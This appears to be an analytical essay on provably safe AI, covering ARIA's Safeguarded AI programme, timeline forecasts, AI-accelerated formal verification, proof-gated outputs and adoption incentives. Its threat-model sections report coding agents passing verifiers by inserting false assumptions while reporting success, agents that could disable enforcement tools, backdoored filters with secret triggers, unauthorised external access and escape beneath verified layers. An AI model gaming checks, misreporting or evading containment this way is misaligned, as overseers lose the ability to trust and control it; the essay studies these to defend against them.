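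AI Futures Project also compared events with its scenario and found that AI was progressing at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo estimates when the automated coder will arrive by assuming 75% of that pace, and also uses 60% in case progress is slower. The table converts the group's dates to values of m, counted from October 2026, and treats a single predicted date as a median.

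| Basis of the forecast | Automated coder | m in years | Chance for N = 2 | Chance for N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace | Mid-2027 | 0.7 | 0.14 | Below 0.001 |
| Progress at 60% of the scenario's pace | Early 2028 | 1.3 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Kokotajlo's median in early 2026 | Mid-2028 | 1.7 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Another author | 60% likely by January 2030 | 2.5 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
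| The same author | 80% likely by January 2035 | 3.6 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The last two rows come from one person. They imply different values of m because he thinks that if the automated coder hasn't arrived by 2030, it becomes less likely in each later year. If he is right, assuming a constant yearly chance is too pessimistic about long programmes.

None of these dates is the deadline, because an AI that replaces programmers may not be able to escape human control. The group separately forecasts an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which comes later and is closer to what guaranteed safe AI is meant to govern. The forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. A larger m suits anyone who expects a slowdown or a long interval between the two events, and an m of 24 suits someone who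 thinks these extrapolations are wrong.

The agreement between the group's methods may also be weaker evidence than it appears. The group was encouraged that extrapolating coding uplift, company revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete gave similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they concede that they may have leaned subconsciously towards the views they already held.

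### How long supporters said it would take

Dalrymple wrote the first version of his plan in 2022 and said it would take 5 to 10 years. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he recalled that the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy thought 30 to 60 years more likely and called the plan hopeless. Counted from 2022, Dalrymple's estimate ends between 2027 and 2032, and Leahy's between 2052 and 2082.

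Disagreement about how hard the work is matters far more when timelines are short. When m is 24, Dalrymple's range gives a 0.84 to 0.97 chance of finishing in time and Leahy's gives 0.20 to 0.47, so the programme might be worth starting even on Leahy's estimate. When m is 2, Dalrymple's range gives 0.13 to 0.71, while Leahy's gives at most about 1 in 8,000.

Dalrymple himself now considers 2027 to 2032 too late for the original purpose, which was to prevent anyone from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence. He says the method would already have to be ready. Even so, he puts the chance of catastrophe below 5%, down from above 70% in 2022, because he expects many AI systems to be well aligned. He now thinks those systems could use formal tools to prove things to one another and to cooperate against rogue ones. This purpose has a later deadline, since the tools would still be useful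 after dangerous AI existed.

### Whether AI shortens the programme as fast as the deadline

The verified microkernel seL4 is the usual benchmark for how much work proofs used to take. According to ARIA, it took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or about 340 lines per person per year. CompCert, a verified C compiler, took six person-years and roughly 100,000 lines of proof.

AI systems now write code far faster than that. ARIA cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. At seL4's rate, verifying 16,000 lines would take about 46 person-years. A kernel is harder to verify than most software, so that figure is probably too high, but a large gap would remain even if it were ten times too high.

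AI is getting better at writing verified code. Tegmark reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, based on a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. ARIA describes the task as writing a program from the specification alone, with a proof that it complies. The benchmark tested off-the-shelf models with no special preparation.

Success rates give a rough estimate of how much labour AI could save. If AI handles 82% of the pieces of a project and people do the rest, the human work falls to 18% and the project goes about 5.6 times faster. At 44% it goes 1.8 times faster, and at 27%, 1.4 times. These estimates are optimistic because the pieces AI fails on are probably the hard ones. Cutting a programme from eight years to two requires a fourfold speedup, which only the 82% rate for Dafny would give, and only if the programme consisted entirely of proving.

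The trend is more favourable than any single figure because, on benchmark tasks at least, AI seems to be shortening the proof work faster than it brings the deadline closer. By Tegmark's figures, automatic verification improved from 68% to 96% in a year, so the share left for people fell from 32% to 4%, an eightfold reduction. In his early 2026 update, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for an automated coder from about four years away to a little more than two.

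Evidence from real software is thinner but supports the same conclusion. In 2024, AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes its proofs in Lean, performed at the level of a silver medallist on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Two years later, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter by Ammann in SoTA Letters, described how a team that develops Lean used a general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a compression library embedded in nearly every computer, into Lean. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns exactly the original data.

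Google DeepMind then spent four weeks on parts of the protocol that the messaging app Signal uses to encrypt messages. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, its AlphaProof Code system verified key guarantees and found no new vulnerabilities. When researchers ran it on old versions with known flaws, it found the flaws and showed that the proofs could not be completed. This second test is useful because a system that approved everything would also have passed the first. The work did not cover the whole app, and people gave input and reviewed results at key stages. Earlier verification by the Signal Foundation also sped up the work, so starting from scratch would have taken longer than four weeks.

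Nobody has published what such proofs cost. Google did the work free of charge and did not disclose its spending. The nearest available figure is a budget in ARIA's cybersecurity call, where ARIA expects a team of two to four people to spend up to £200,000 on computing in each eight-week cycle. Six weeks of each cycle go to building and verifying, which gives a team of four about half a person-year of labour. ARIA does not ask teams to verify something as large as seL4 in one cycle, but as an illustration, if that took as much labour as it did originally, a team of four would need AI to multiply its labour by almost 60.

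### What a cheaper proof leaves undone

In the benchmark, people had already supplied the specification, and much of the difficulty of guaranteed safe AI lies in writing one. For example, a program that copied every file without compressing it would satisfy the zlib theorem as Ammann describes it, because the original data would come back intact. The theorem also covers only files that the compressor produced, but an attacker would send a corrupted one. Further theorems could close both gaps, but someone has to think of them.

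Sometimes a formal description of the system is missing as well. A proof about compiled code needs a formal account of what each processor instruction does. ARIA notes that manufacturers typically describe the instructions only in prose, in documents hundreds of pages long, whose ambiguities surface when two processors behave differently. Researchers are still working out how to describe the order in which several processors see changes to shared memory. Proof effort has also tended to grow faster than system size, and benchmarks made of separate tasks do not measure this.

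Suppose an eight-year programme consists of six years of coding and proving and two years of specifying, modelling and installing. If AI makes the first part 20 times faster and doesn't change the second, the total falls to 2.3 years, and with an m of 2 the chance of finishing first rises from 0.06 to 0.45. If the split is four years and four years, the same speed-up reduces the total to 4.2 years and raises the chance to 0.23. Even instant coding and proving would raise it only to 0.25.

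Auditing large models of the world could take a great deal of human work. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with AI assistance, auditing a formal version of what science knows about the Earth. People can't save time by handing all of this work to AI, because they are auditing the assumptions to avoid taking the AI's word for them.

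ARIA's timetable is a small test of the programme's speed. In June 2025, ARIA expected the theory team to hand over its modelling language in September 2026 and the software teams to finish building on it by August or September 2027. In the 2026 interview, Dalrymple said the theory would appear in September and the first useful tools at the end of 2027, and described this as on track. AI had advanced faster than he expected in the intervening year, but the date for the tools did not get any earlier. ARIA had also widened the toolkit, so it may have used some of the faster progress to attempt more.

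The automated coder would signal that the deadline was near, but it would also speed up the programme. If researchers could leave nearly all the coding and proving until then, the date of its arrival would matter less than the gap between it and the first AI systems dangerous enough to need a guarantee. The remaining human work would have to fit into that gap. The author who gave 60% for January 2030 wrote in the update from AI Futures Project that AI research on computer hardware would make gaps of five years or more quite unlikely. This is a reason to write specifications and world models now and leave the proofs for later, since AI will do the proofs fastest.

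### The award that ARIA cancelled

ARIA has had to base funding decisions on these judgements. Its original plan for a gatekeeper relied on machine-learning work that it meant to fund with a single £18 million award, almost a third of the programme's £59 million. In April 2025, ARIA said the winner would adapt leading AI models to the gatekeeper's tasks, from writing world models to training controllers.

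Because the finished system might help people with harmful aims, ARIA required the winner of the award to be a UK non-profit with strong security and a board whose sole mission was the public good. Companies and universities could not host the work directly, though they could set up a separate non-profit. Applicants also needed at least £3.6 million in conditional promises from other funders. ARIA set aside £1 million so that up to five teams could spend three and a half months writing proposals, and warned that it might then fund none of them. The winner would have had two years, from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027, to recruit, secure its premises and do the research.

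Applications closed on 1 October 2025, and on 28 November ARIA announced that it had stopped. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements showed the same pattern. He had told colleagues that they would probably choose no team. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they could just stop, Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed.

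Dalrymple thought that AI companies would soon produce most of the machine learning anyway, so a dedicated team would add little. He had not concluded that it was too hard to finish in time. Suppose, for illustration, that in 2024 the capabilities had a 20% chance of arriving by 2027 without ARIA's money and a 50% chance with it. By late 2025, the chances might be 80% without it and 85% with it. Success would have become much more likely, but the grant's contribution would have fallen from 30 percentage points to 5.

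The later results partly support him. The zlib team used a general-purpose model without special training in theorem proving, and Google DeepMind itself paid for the Signal work. But neither involved a world model of anything physical, which was a large part of what the award was for. ARIA is betting that general progress will produce such models too.

### What the money bought instead

The £18 million went to tools. The original toolkit was meant to help experts certify controllers for physical systems such as power grids. According to ARIA, the new toolkit also covers software and hardware verification, groups of AI agents whose work people can audit, and more informal knowledge.

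Much of the work is rebuilding proof tools for AI users. ARIA notes that existing proof systems were designed for people, who work slowly and mostly on text files. Its planned replacement resembles a database in which many AI agents work on their own copies at once. An agent can make a change conditional on an accompanying proof, and the checker examines only what is new. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their models on such tools, because a proof checker is much harder to game than a set of tests. That would improve the models the toolkit relies on, at no cost to ARIA.

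ARIA then changed its planned demonstrations. It had intended to pick two to four areas, such as energy or transport, and have deployable products by the end of 2027. Instead, it dropped the second round of funding for these physical applications and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. It says on the programme page that AI progress had disproved the assumption that companies might keep high-risk AI from the public. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful models than general-purpose chat services, and this became less useful once those services offered the models anyway. Teams already working on physical applications kept their contracts to the scheduled end.

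Hope of international agreement has faded as well. ARIA's 2026 thesis says only that timely consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. In his interview for The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple explains that until 2025 he had assumed every country with enough computing power to be dangerous would agree to use AI by a safe method. He gave up this assumption after Reuters reported a Chinese effort to end the country's dependence on foreign chip-making machines. Even if the effort fails, he argues, China's leaders have reason to believe it will succeed, and so have less reason to agree to a slowdown. In ARIA's 2024 game, a player should choose the safe design only if its rival is at least 57% likely to do the same. In effect, Dalrymple now judges that chance to be lower.

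He still thinks the method is technically feasible, and that the United States and China could reach a narrower agreement restricting the most capable models to vetted organisations. He thinks a warning incident could also revive the wider agreement, but considers this unlikely.

Ammann took over as director in 2026, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. In May she published a thesis that set out the new plan in one place.

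| | Plan in 2025 | Plan since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget and end date | £59 million, end of 2027 | The same |
| Machine learning | One £18 million award to a non-profit | No award; use models that companies develop |
| Tools | For certifying physical control systems | Wider scope, with the £18 million added |
| Demonstrations | Two to four physical applications | Cybersecurity first, other fields as the tools mature |
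| Route to safety | International agreement on gatekeepers | A society better able to withstand attacks |

Shorter timelines changed what ARIA bought, but the programme kept its budget, its end date and its existing contracts for tools. It is still a retreat for anyone who valued the programme mainly as a route to gatekeepers for superhuman AI, because most of the money now pays for things that would be useful without any gatekeeper, and ARIA leaves the most ambitious applications to others after 2027.

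Cybersecurity makes sense as a choice under short timelines because lateness does less harm there. A gatekeeper that arrives after an uncontrollable system achieves nothing, but a verified component that arrived two years into a ten-year cyber threat would still protect its users for the other eight. ARIA argues from recent cases that attackers with capable AI are already a problem. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser Firefox in two weeks, and another Anthropic model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Dalrymple adds that researchers in information technology find out sooner whether something works.

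ARIA has also made the work shorter. Its £20 million cybersecurity call divides each project into eight-week cycles. A team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, an independent group attacks it for one, and in the last week the team reviews the results and chooses its next target with ARIA. With an m of 2, a component that takes eight weeks has about a 95% chance of beating the deadline, but this leaves out the time needed to install it. Ammann points out in SoTA Letters that operators have to fit ordinary security fixes around old equipment and systems that cannot be switched off. If operators took two years to install a verified component, its chance would drop to about 47%, and faster proofs would hardly change that. ARIA therefore judges applicants partly on whether they can get their components into use.

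ARIA planned to fund three to six building teams and has since announced eight projects, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call remains open, with quarterly reviews, and ARIA has left open whether the state of the technology will justify another call in 2027. Projects under the current call must finish by the end of November 2027. Based on Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder, they have about a 63% chance of finishing before the automated coder arrives. A gatekeeper completed in 2032, the late end of Dalrymple's original estimate, would have about a 9% chance.

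## Which threats a proof requirement on AI outputs would stop

Even if a guarantee is ready in time, it protects people only from certain dangers. One way to apply guarantees to powerful AI is to release only proof-gated outputs, which come with a valid proof certificate. A simple program checks the certificate, so the requirement works whatever the AI system is trying to do. But it stops only harms that the specification rules out, and only if the output has to pass the check before it can affect anything.

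### From request to release

A water company that runs its pumps over the internet might want a new filter program in front of them. Under a proof requirement, it would get the program in four steps.

1. The company writes a specification: the filter passes a message to the pumps only if the control room has signed it.
2. An AI system returns a filter and a certificate, which lists reasoning steps to show that the filter meets the specification for every possible message.
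3. A checker, a small program the company trusts, goes through the steps and accepts or rejects the certificate.
4. If the checker accepts, the company installs the filter. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

Let φ be the specification, o the output and c the certificate. The checker is sound if, for every o and c,

check(φ, o, c) = accept implies that o satisfies φ

The guarantee covers every output and certificate, including any that a hostile AI might design to fool the checker. The checker may reject a good filter because its certificate has a gap, which delays the company but does not reduce safety.

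Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example of a certificate short enough to check by hand. Proving that no attack exists often means showing that no situation satisfies a whole list of conditions. Let x and y be two yes-or-no facts about a message, and suppose an attack would need all four of these conditions to hold:

- x or y
- x or not y
- not x or y
- not x or not y

The certificate has two steps. The first is that x must be true, based on the top two conditions. The checker confirms this by setting x to false, which makes one condition require y and the other forbid it. The second step uses the bottom two conditions, which contradict each other in the same way when x is true. So no such attack can exist, and the checker doesn't have to search because each step lists the conditions it relies on.

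Proof-carrying code used this arrangement for programs in the 1990s. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes extending it to any action an AI agent attempts. The customer sets a policy, the agent submits an action with a certificate, and the verifier checks the certificate without repeating the agent's work or seeing all the private data behind it.

### What people still have to trust

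The water company still has to trust the specification, the checker, the hardware they run on, and the channel to the pumps. Philipp tested several of these by building a system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs, assuming that any agent might cheat to get a passing verdict. He cites a coding agent that got past failing proof steps by adding an assumption and still reported success. Another model learned to pass a verifier by adding a false assumption. Anything can be proved from a false assumption, so the verifier will then accept a program as meeting any specification.

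In Philipp's system, a person reviews each specification, and software then prevents the agents that work from it from editing it. Another check fails if the unproved assumptions in the code differ from a declared list. These measures protect a specification from tampering, but Philipp warns that the protected specification can itself be wrong.

Philipp found errors in three existing proof checkers and in five solvers, which are programs that search for solutions to lists of conditions. Four of the solvers could report that no solution exists when one does, which in a security analysis would mean missing a real attack. He therefore built two verified checkers for most kinds of certificate, so that a false certificate has to pass both.

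Even a sound checker can report the wrong verdict. Philipp deliberately introduced errors into one of his own checkers, including swapping the instructions for reporting success and failure. The altered program still passed verification, but it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. He then extended the proof to cover the reported verdict.

When the developer attacked the whole system with planted defects, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforce the process around them let attacks through in six places. He fixed these and tested again. He was testing his own system, but the results suggest that cheating agents will more often get past the surrounding tools than past the checkers. Those tools also run under the same operating-system account as the agents, so an agent might be able to disable them deliberately.

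Philipp's threat model, his account of who or what causes harm and how, leaves out attacks on the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proofs to the hardware, with chips and sensors that detect tampering and erase their private keys. Without such hardware, an attacker who can physically reach the machine may not need to defeat the proof.

### Agents that act before they submit anything

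Checking the finished filter doesn't constrain what the AI does while writing it. An agent with an internet connection could attack another company before submitting anything. To prevent this, engineers have to treat every action as an output and check it before the agent can carry it out.

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) does this for PocketFlow, a small framework for building AI agents. The proof treats the AI as a procedure that can return any action from a fixed set of types, and shows that the framework lets an action take effect only if the policy allows it. Like the water-tank proof, it works by induction. The framework starts in a state that matches a simpler model, and each of its steps matches a step of that model, which never breaks the policy. Because the proof covers every action the AI could request, it holds regardless of the AI's intelligence or goals.

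The proof assumes that every outside effect passes through the framework. It doesn't cover bugs in the programming language, operating system, sandbox or hardware underneath. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that went undiscovered for nearly a decade, and recommend using ordinary sandboxing as well. The policy also has to be narrow, because if it lets an agent run any command, the proof establishes almost nothing about what the agent can do.

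In several incidents in 2026, AI agents accessed external systems without their developers' authorisation. Verified isolation would stop such an agent if it requested a forbidden connection through the verified layer, whatever its reason, but not if it escaped through a flaw beneath that layer or used a connection the operators had allowed by mistake.

### Threat by threat

The table lists the main threats, splitting some by whether the specification covers the harm. "Blocked" means the proof requirement would stop the threat if the specification, checker, hardware and channel all work.

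| Threat | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake in AI-written code that breaks the specification | Blocked | No valid certificate exists for the faulty code |
| Honest mistake that the specification doesn't cover | Untouched | The proof takes the specification as given |
| Sabotage by a misaligned model that breaks the specification | Blocked | The check doesn't depend on the model's intentions |
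| Sabotage that the specification allows | Reduced | The model can choose only among permitted outputs |
| Misuse by a customer that the provider's own rule forbids | Blocked | The customer can't change that rule |
| Misuse of an output that also has harmless uses | Untouched | The same output serves both purposes |
| Outsiders attacking infrastructure with AI | Reduced | Verified parts lack certain flaws, but attackers have other ways in |
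| A developer or state that declines the requirement | Untouched | Its outputs never reach a checker |
| Persuasion | Untouched | Nobody has a formal rule for fair persuasion |
| Gradual dependence | Untouched, perhaps worse | Every output can be correct while people lose the ability to manage without the system |

A misaligned model might write a filter that also passes any message containing a secret phrase. That violates the water company's specification, so the model can't supply a valid certificate. But the specification requires only that unsigned messages be blocked, so a filter that blocks everything satisfies it. The model could write a filter that works normally until a chosen date and then drops the control room's order to stop the pumps. The company can close this gap by requiring the filter to deliver every signed message within a second. A misaligned model would look for gaps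 like this one, which an honest model would fall into only by accident.

Whether a proof requirement would stop misuse depends on who writes the specification. If the customer does, a certificate shows only that the product does what the customer wants, even if that is breaking into hospital networks. ARIA conceded in its first thesis that its machine-learning work, if successful, would substantially facilitate misuse as well as reduce accidents. A provider can add its own rule, ψ, and release only outputs that satisfy both ψ and the customer's specification, φ. This works for a list of banned DNA sequences, but no rule about a program that scans networks for weaknesses can separate defenders from attackers.

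Some rules don't require judging a customer's purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues give one example, a data centre where an AI system allocates computing power under a specification that includes legal limits on computing and protection against break-ins. The specification can exclude unauthorised programs without anyone deciding what their owners intend.

Against outside attackers, only defenders would apply the proof requirement, because attackers won't submit their own AI's outputs to a checker. Educated Guesswork (2026) says AI models are very effective at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that the current situation favours attackers.

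How much verified software helps depends on where it sits. Suppose the water company has ten programs exposed to the internet, each with an independent 20% chance of containing an exploitable flaw. The chance that at least one has such a flaw is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the company verifies five of them, and the proofs rule out all such flaws, the chance is still 67%. If it verifies nine, the chance falls to 20%. A verified filter in front of all ten helps more and needs only one proof, because an attacker without the signing key can't reach the programs behind it.

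In an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall as his leading candidate for a demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires. Even a formally verified firewall can't stop someone who steals a signing key or bribes an operator.

The requirement is harder to enforce against a developer or state that refuses it. Hardware could extend it to some unwilling developers. Dalrymple and colleagues propose AI chips that provably work only in certain places or for a limited time. These would bind a developer that has to buy its chips from a cooperating supplier, but not a state that makes its own.

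Moon and Varshney explicitly exclude truthfulness and deception from what their method can guarantee. An agent behind a perfect boundary can still persuade its operator to change the policy. Reliable outputs may also speed up gradual dependence, since people are more willing to hand work to systems that rarely fail. In its 2026 thesis, ARIA raises the related question of whether institutions can absorb the technology without people losing the means to keep those institutions serving their interests.

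### The same technology, ranked high and low

Two people who agree on every entry in that table can still rank the field very differently if they expect harm from different sources. In this invented example, both expect the requirement to remove the same share of each threat.

| Threat | Share removed | Share of total risk, person A | Share of total risk, person B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistakes in AI-written code | 50% | 20% | 1% |
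| Sabotage by a misaligned model | 40% | 15% | 4% |
| Misuse by customers | 20% | 15% | 3% |
| Outsiders attacking infrastructure | 40% | 40% | 2% |
| Developers or states that decline | 0% | 5% | 60% |
| Persuasion and dependence | 0% | 5% | 30% |
| Total risk removed | | 35% | 3.5% |

If another programme would remove 10% of the risk for the same money, A would fund the proofs and B would fund the other programme. A successful demonstration wouldn't change B's mind, because B already believes the technology works.

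Kathleen Fisher and Byron Cook have concerns closer to A's. Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, led the American defence programme that tested verified software on a helicopter, and Cook works on automated reasoning at Amazon Web Services. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update* (2025), they explain how formal methods can harden critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks. Their argument doesn't depend on agreement among AI developers or on AI systems ever pursuing goals of their own.

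Dalrymple's view has changed with the threat he has in mind. Since he stopped expecting every powerful country to accept the method, he has mainly wanted to use the tools to strengthen society's defences.

Ammann gives more weight to sabotage because she hopes to get useful work from AI systems that nobody can trust. Hatfield-Dodds also sees value in secure software, but his objection that anyone can turn tools into agents is about people who would avoid the check. Someone who expects most of the danger to come from such people should rank the requirement low, even if every proof is perfect.

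### Who would adopt the requirement

An organisation has a reason to adopt the requirement if the losses avoided exceed the cost of adoption. Let p be the yearly chance of a serious failure, r the share of such failures that the requirement prevents, and L the organisation's own loss from a failure. The expected yearly benefit is p × r × L.

If p is 2%, r is 60% and L is £50 million for the water company, the benefit is £600,000 a year, so a requirement that costs £100,000 is worth paying for. A maker of internet-connected kettles might have the same p and r. Hackers who control its kettles could also cause £50 million of damage by overloading the power grid, but the maker would lose only £1 million. Its own benefit is £12,000, which is less than the requirement costs, so it declines, although the requirement would do society just as much good. A law that made the maker pay for the damage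 would change its decision.

ARIA originally looked for applications where customers already wanted assurance. In its first thesis, it preferred fields where unreliability was keeping AI out, because a proof there could open a market instead of slowing down an existing product. ARIA's programme page describes a team working on drug supply chains that interviewed more than 80 professionals to find promising uses. Interviews can establish demand, but they can't show that customers will pay for proofs when a cheaper system without them performs well.

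Competition between AI developers is harder for a proof requirement to address, because each developer also loses any business the requirement delays or prevents. In its first thesis, ARIA argued that rivals could rationally agree to use only guaranteed systems if two conditions held. Work on these systems would have to make superhuman AI safe for full use within 15 years, and until then the systems would have to yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI.

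ARIA thought people then expected 30 years and 3%. It hoped a successful programme would shift those expectations to 13 years and 6%, and thought the reality after such a programme would be 10 years and 20%. In ARIA's model, much of the obstacle was what people believed, and a demonstration could remove it. The figures were assumptions, and the yield also depends on how much valuable AI work produces something a program can check.

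A certificate also has to persuade people who didn't produce it. A vendor may not want to reveal its code to a regulator who doubts that the proof is about the system in use, which is one reason researchers are interested in certificates that hide private data. ARIA made its toolkit open source partly so that patents and licences wouldn't stop rivals from checking each other's certificates. In a 2025 report for the Institute for Progress, Ammann presents verification in AI hardware as a way to spread AI faster, build trust and limit misuse. That argument may appeal to companies that would resist a safety rule.

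### ARIA's choice of threat

ARIA changed the threat it was defending against when it turned to societal resilience. In its first thesis, it wanted specifications to focus on harm that the AI-controlled system itself might cause, such as a grid controller triggering a blackout. ARIA says its current call is for teams to protect software components under stated threat models. The change was partly one of emphasis, since ARIA also hoped in the first thesis to make civilisation less vulnerable to rogue AI.

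The water company's filter blocks an unsigned message whether it comes from a criminal, a foreign state or an escaped AI system. It therefore gives some protection even against a rival developer that rejects the proof requirement, as long as the attack has to pass through verified software. In ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem* (2026), a co-author of an expert consultation on AI and cybersecurity similarly argues that limiting the release of a dangerous model isn't enough, and that building resilience across the whole system matters much more.

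The drawback is that an AI system outside the protected infrastructure remains unconstrained. It can still manipulate voters, help design a virus or gain control of companies by legal means. Funders who expect an AI catastrophe to begin with attacks on computer networks should therefore prefer ARIA's new plan to a gatekeeper that rivals can refuse to use. Those who expect it to begin with persuasion or economic power have little reason to fund either plan.

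## How much high-stakes AI use produces something that can be checked

A proof requirement protects people only where a program can check an AI system's output against a formal statement. Code is the clearest example, and AI companies publish figures that give a rough idea of how much AI use produces code. Those figures don't show how much of the risk from AI involves code, which matters more for ranking provable safety.

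### Sorting uses by what they produce

An output is checkable to the extent that someone can write down, in a form a computer can read, what would make it acceptable. People can often do this for the core of the job when the output is code, a chip design, mathematics, a control policy or an optimised plan, but only for fragments of advice, negotiation, research judgement and open-ended action.

| AI output | What a program can check | What people still have to judge |
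|---|---|---|
| Code | That it meets its specification on every input | Whether the specification asks for the right thing |
| Chip design | That the circuit carries out each instruction as documented | Whether the manufactured chip matches the design |
| Mathematics | Every step of a formal proof | Whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended |
| Control policy | That the modelled machine stays within its limits | Whether the model fits the real machine |
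| Optimised plan | That it respects stated limits, and often that no plan is cheaper | Whether the forecasts and priorities are right |
| Advice | Its arithmetic and quotations | Whether it suits the person |
| Negotiation | That an offer stays within a mandate | Whether the terms are good and the tactics fair |
| Research judgement | The calculations behind it | Which question is worth pursuing |
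| Open-ended action | That each step is of a permitted kind | What the steps add up to |

Whether an output can be checked has little to do with how difficult it was to produce. A program can check a formal proof of a theorem that took mathematicians decades, but it can't check a letter of condolence. Not all code can be fully checked either. A request for a website, unlike one for a function that sorts a list, leaves most of the choices open, and a proof can cover only the choices that someone has written down. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) rated how much each kind of output left to the AI's discretion, and apps, websites and games were among the highest.

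### A dispatch plan and a clinical trial

ARIA wants to make AI trustworthy in both grid balancing and clinical trial design, but a program can check much more of the work in grid balancing.

A grid dispatch plan sets how much power each station will produce. Suppose demand is 100 MW, station A can supply up to 60 MW at £20 per megawatt-hour, and station B can supply up to 80 MW at £50. An AI proposes 60 MW from A and 40 MW from B, which costs £3,200 an hour. A program can confirm that the plan meets demand and respects both limits. It can also confirm that no plan is cheaper. If A supplies a MW, the cost is

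20a + 50(100 − a) = 5,000 − 30a

and because a is at most 60, the cost is at least £3,200. When all the costs and limits are linear, a certificate of this kind exists however many stations and power lines there are. Decisions about starting up and shutting down stations break that structure and can make certificates much longer.

The program can't confirm that demand will be 100 MW. If demand reaches 150 MW, the two stations can supply only 140 MW, and some customers lose power even though the certificate was valid. Engineers could require a plan that works for any demand from 90 to 130 MW, but someone would still have to choose that range. People also have to decide whom to disconnect in a shortage. ARIA therefore describes the guarantees on such planning tools as "relative to a formal model".

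A clinical trial design sets out who receives a drug, what doctors measure and when the trial stops. Suppose 20% of patients die under the current treatment, and the designers hope the drug will reduce this to 15%. A standard formula shows that about 1,200 patients in each group give a 90% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% chance of a false positive if the drug does nothing. A program can check this calculation and the stopping rule. For example, if doctors analyse the results twice, and each analysis has a 2.5% chance of a false positive, the total chance of a false positive is at most 5%.

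Nobody can prove in advance that the drug will reduce the death rate to 15%, since the trial exists to find out what the drug does. If the drug reduces the rate only to 17.5%, the same trial has about a 35% chance of detecting the benefit. A program also can't determine whether the volunteers resemble future patients or whether it is right to give some of them a placebo. The most dangerous choice may be the first dose, which depends on biology that nobody can yet model soundly.

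ARIA lists trial optimisation alongside epidemiology and climate models, and suggests that verifiers in such fields may have to check consistency instead of correctness. A consistency check could catch a protocol that excludes patients with kidney disease on one page and sets a dose for them on another, but it would pass a protocol that was consistently wrong. A program can check a dispatch plan for overloaded lines, one of the main dangers of a bad plan, but it can't check for most of the dangers of a bad trial.

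### What the usage data count

Companies mostly publish figures on AI use in general, not on high-stakes use, and the share that is code depends on what they count.

In its June report, Anthropic sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Code and technical work made up about a sixth. Conversational outputs such as explanations and guidance made up about a third, and written deliverables such as documents and presentations made up another third. These figures cover Claude's chat service and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, but not Claude Code, the programming agent.

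In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) matched conversations to occupations instead, and found that 35% of February conversations on its chat service involved computer and mathematical tasks. The two figures don't show that coding fell by half. A programmer who asks why a program crashed is doing a computer task but may receive only an explanation. Some coding had also moved from the chat service to Claude Code.

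Consumer data probably understate the use of AI for code, for a similar reason. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the leading uses of individual ChatGPT accounts are practical guidance, writing and information-seeking. But *Signals individual data* (2026), from the same project, notes that its figures exclude business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating work to agents, and so probably underrepresent technical use.

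*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026, fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex, OpenAI's agent, in the previous 28 days, but it produced 16.5% of the output tokens that individual users received from ChatGPT and Codex combined. Among organisations, 17.3% of users had used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the output tokens. One can therefore call agents a niche product or the main way businesses use OpenAI's models, depending on whether one counts people or tokens.

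Not all of Codex's text is code. Software work was the largest use in every group Johnston and colleagues studied, but it included explaining existing programs and running systems, and people also used Codex for documents and research. If half to nine-tenths of Codex's text is code or similar, and a sixth of ChatGPT's is, as in Claude's conversations, then code or similar would make up roughly 38% to 63% of the combined Codex and ChatGPT text for organisations and 22% to 29% for individuals. These ranges rest on guesses and on a Claude figure that counts conversations, not tokens.

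Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to a company filing that Rai describes in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. This figure measures the share of code that AI writes, not the share of AI use that produces code.

### Why a share of use is not a share of risk

Let u be the share of use that produces checkable outputs, and let k be how many times more risk an average use of any other kind carries. The share of risk that passes through checkable outputs is then

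u / (u + k(1 − u))

If u is 50%, this share is 9% when k is 10 and 91% when k is 0.1. The usage data help to estimate u but provide almost no information about k.

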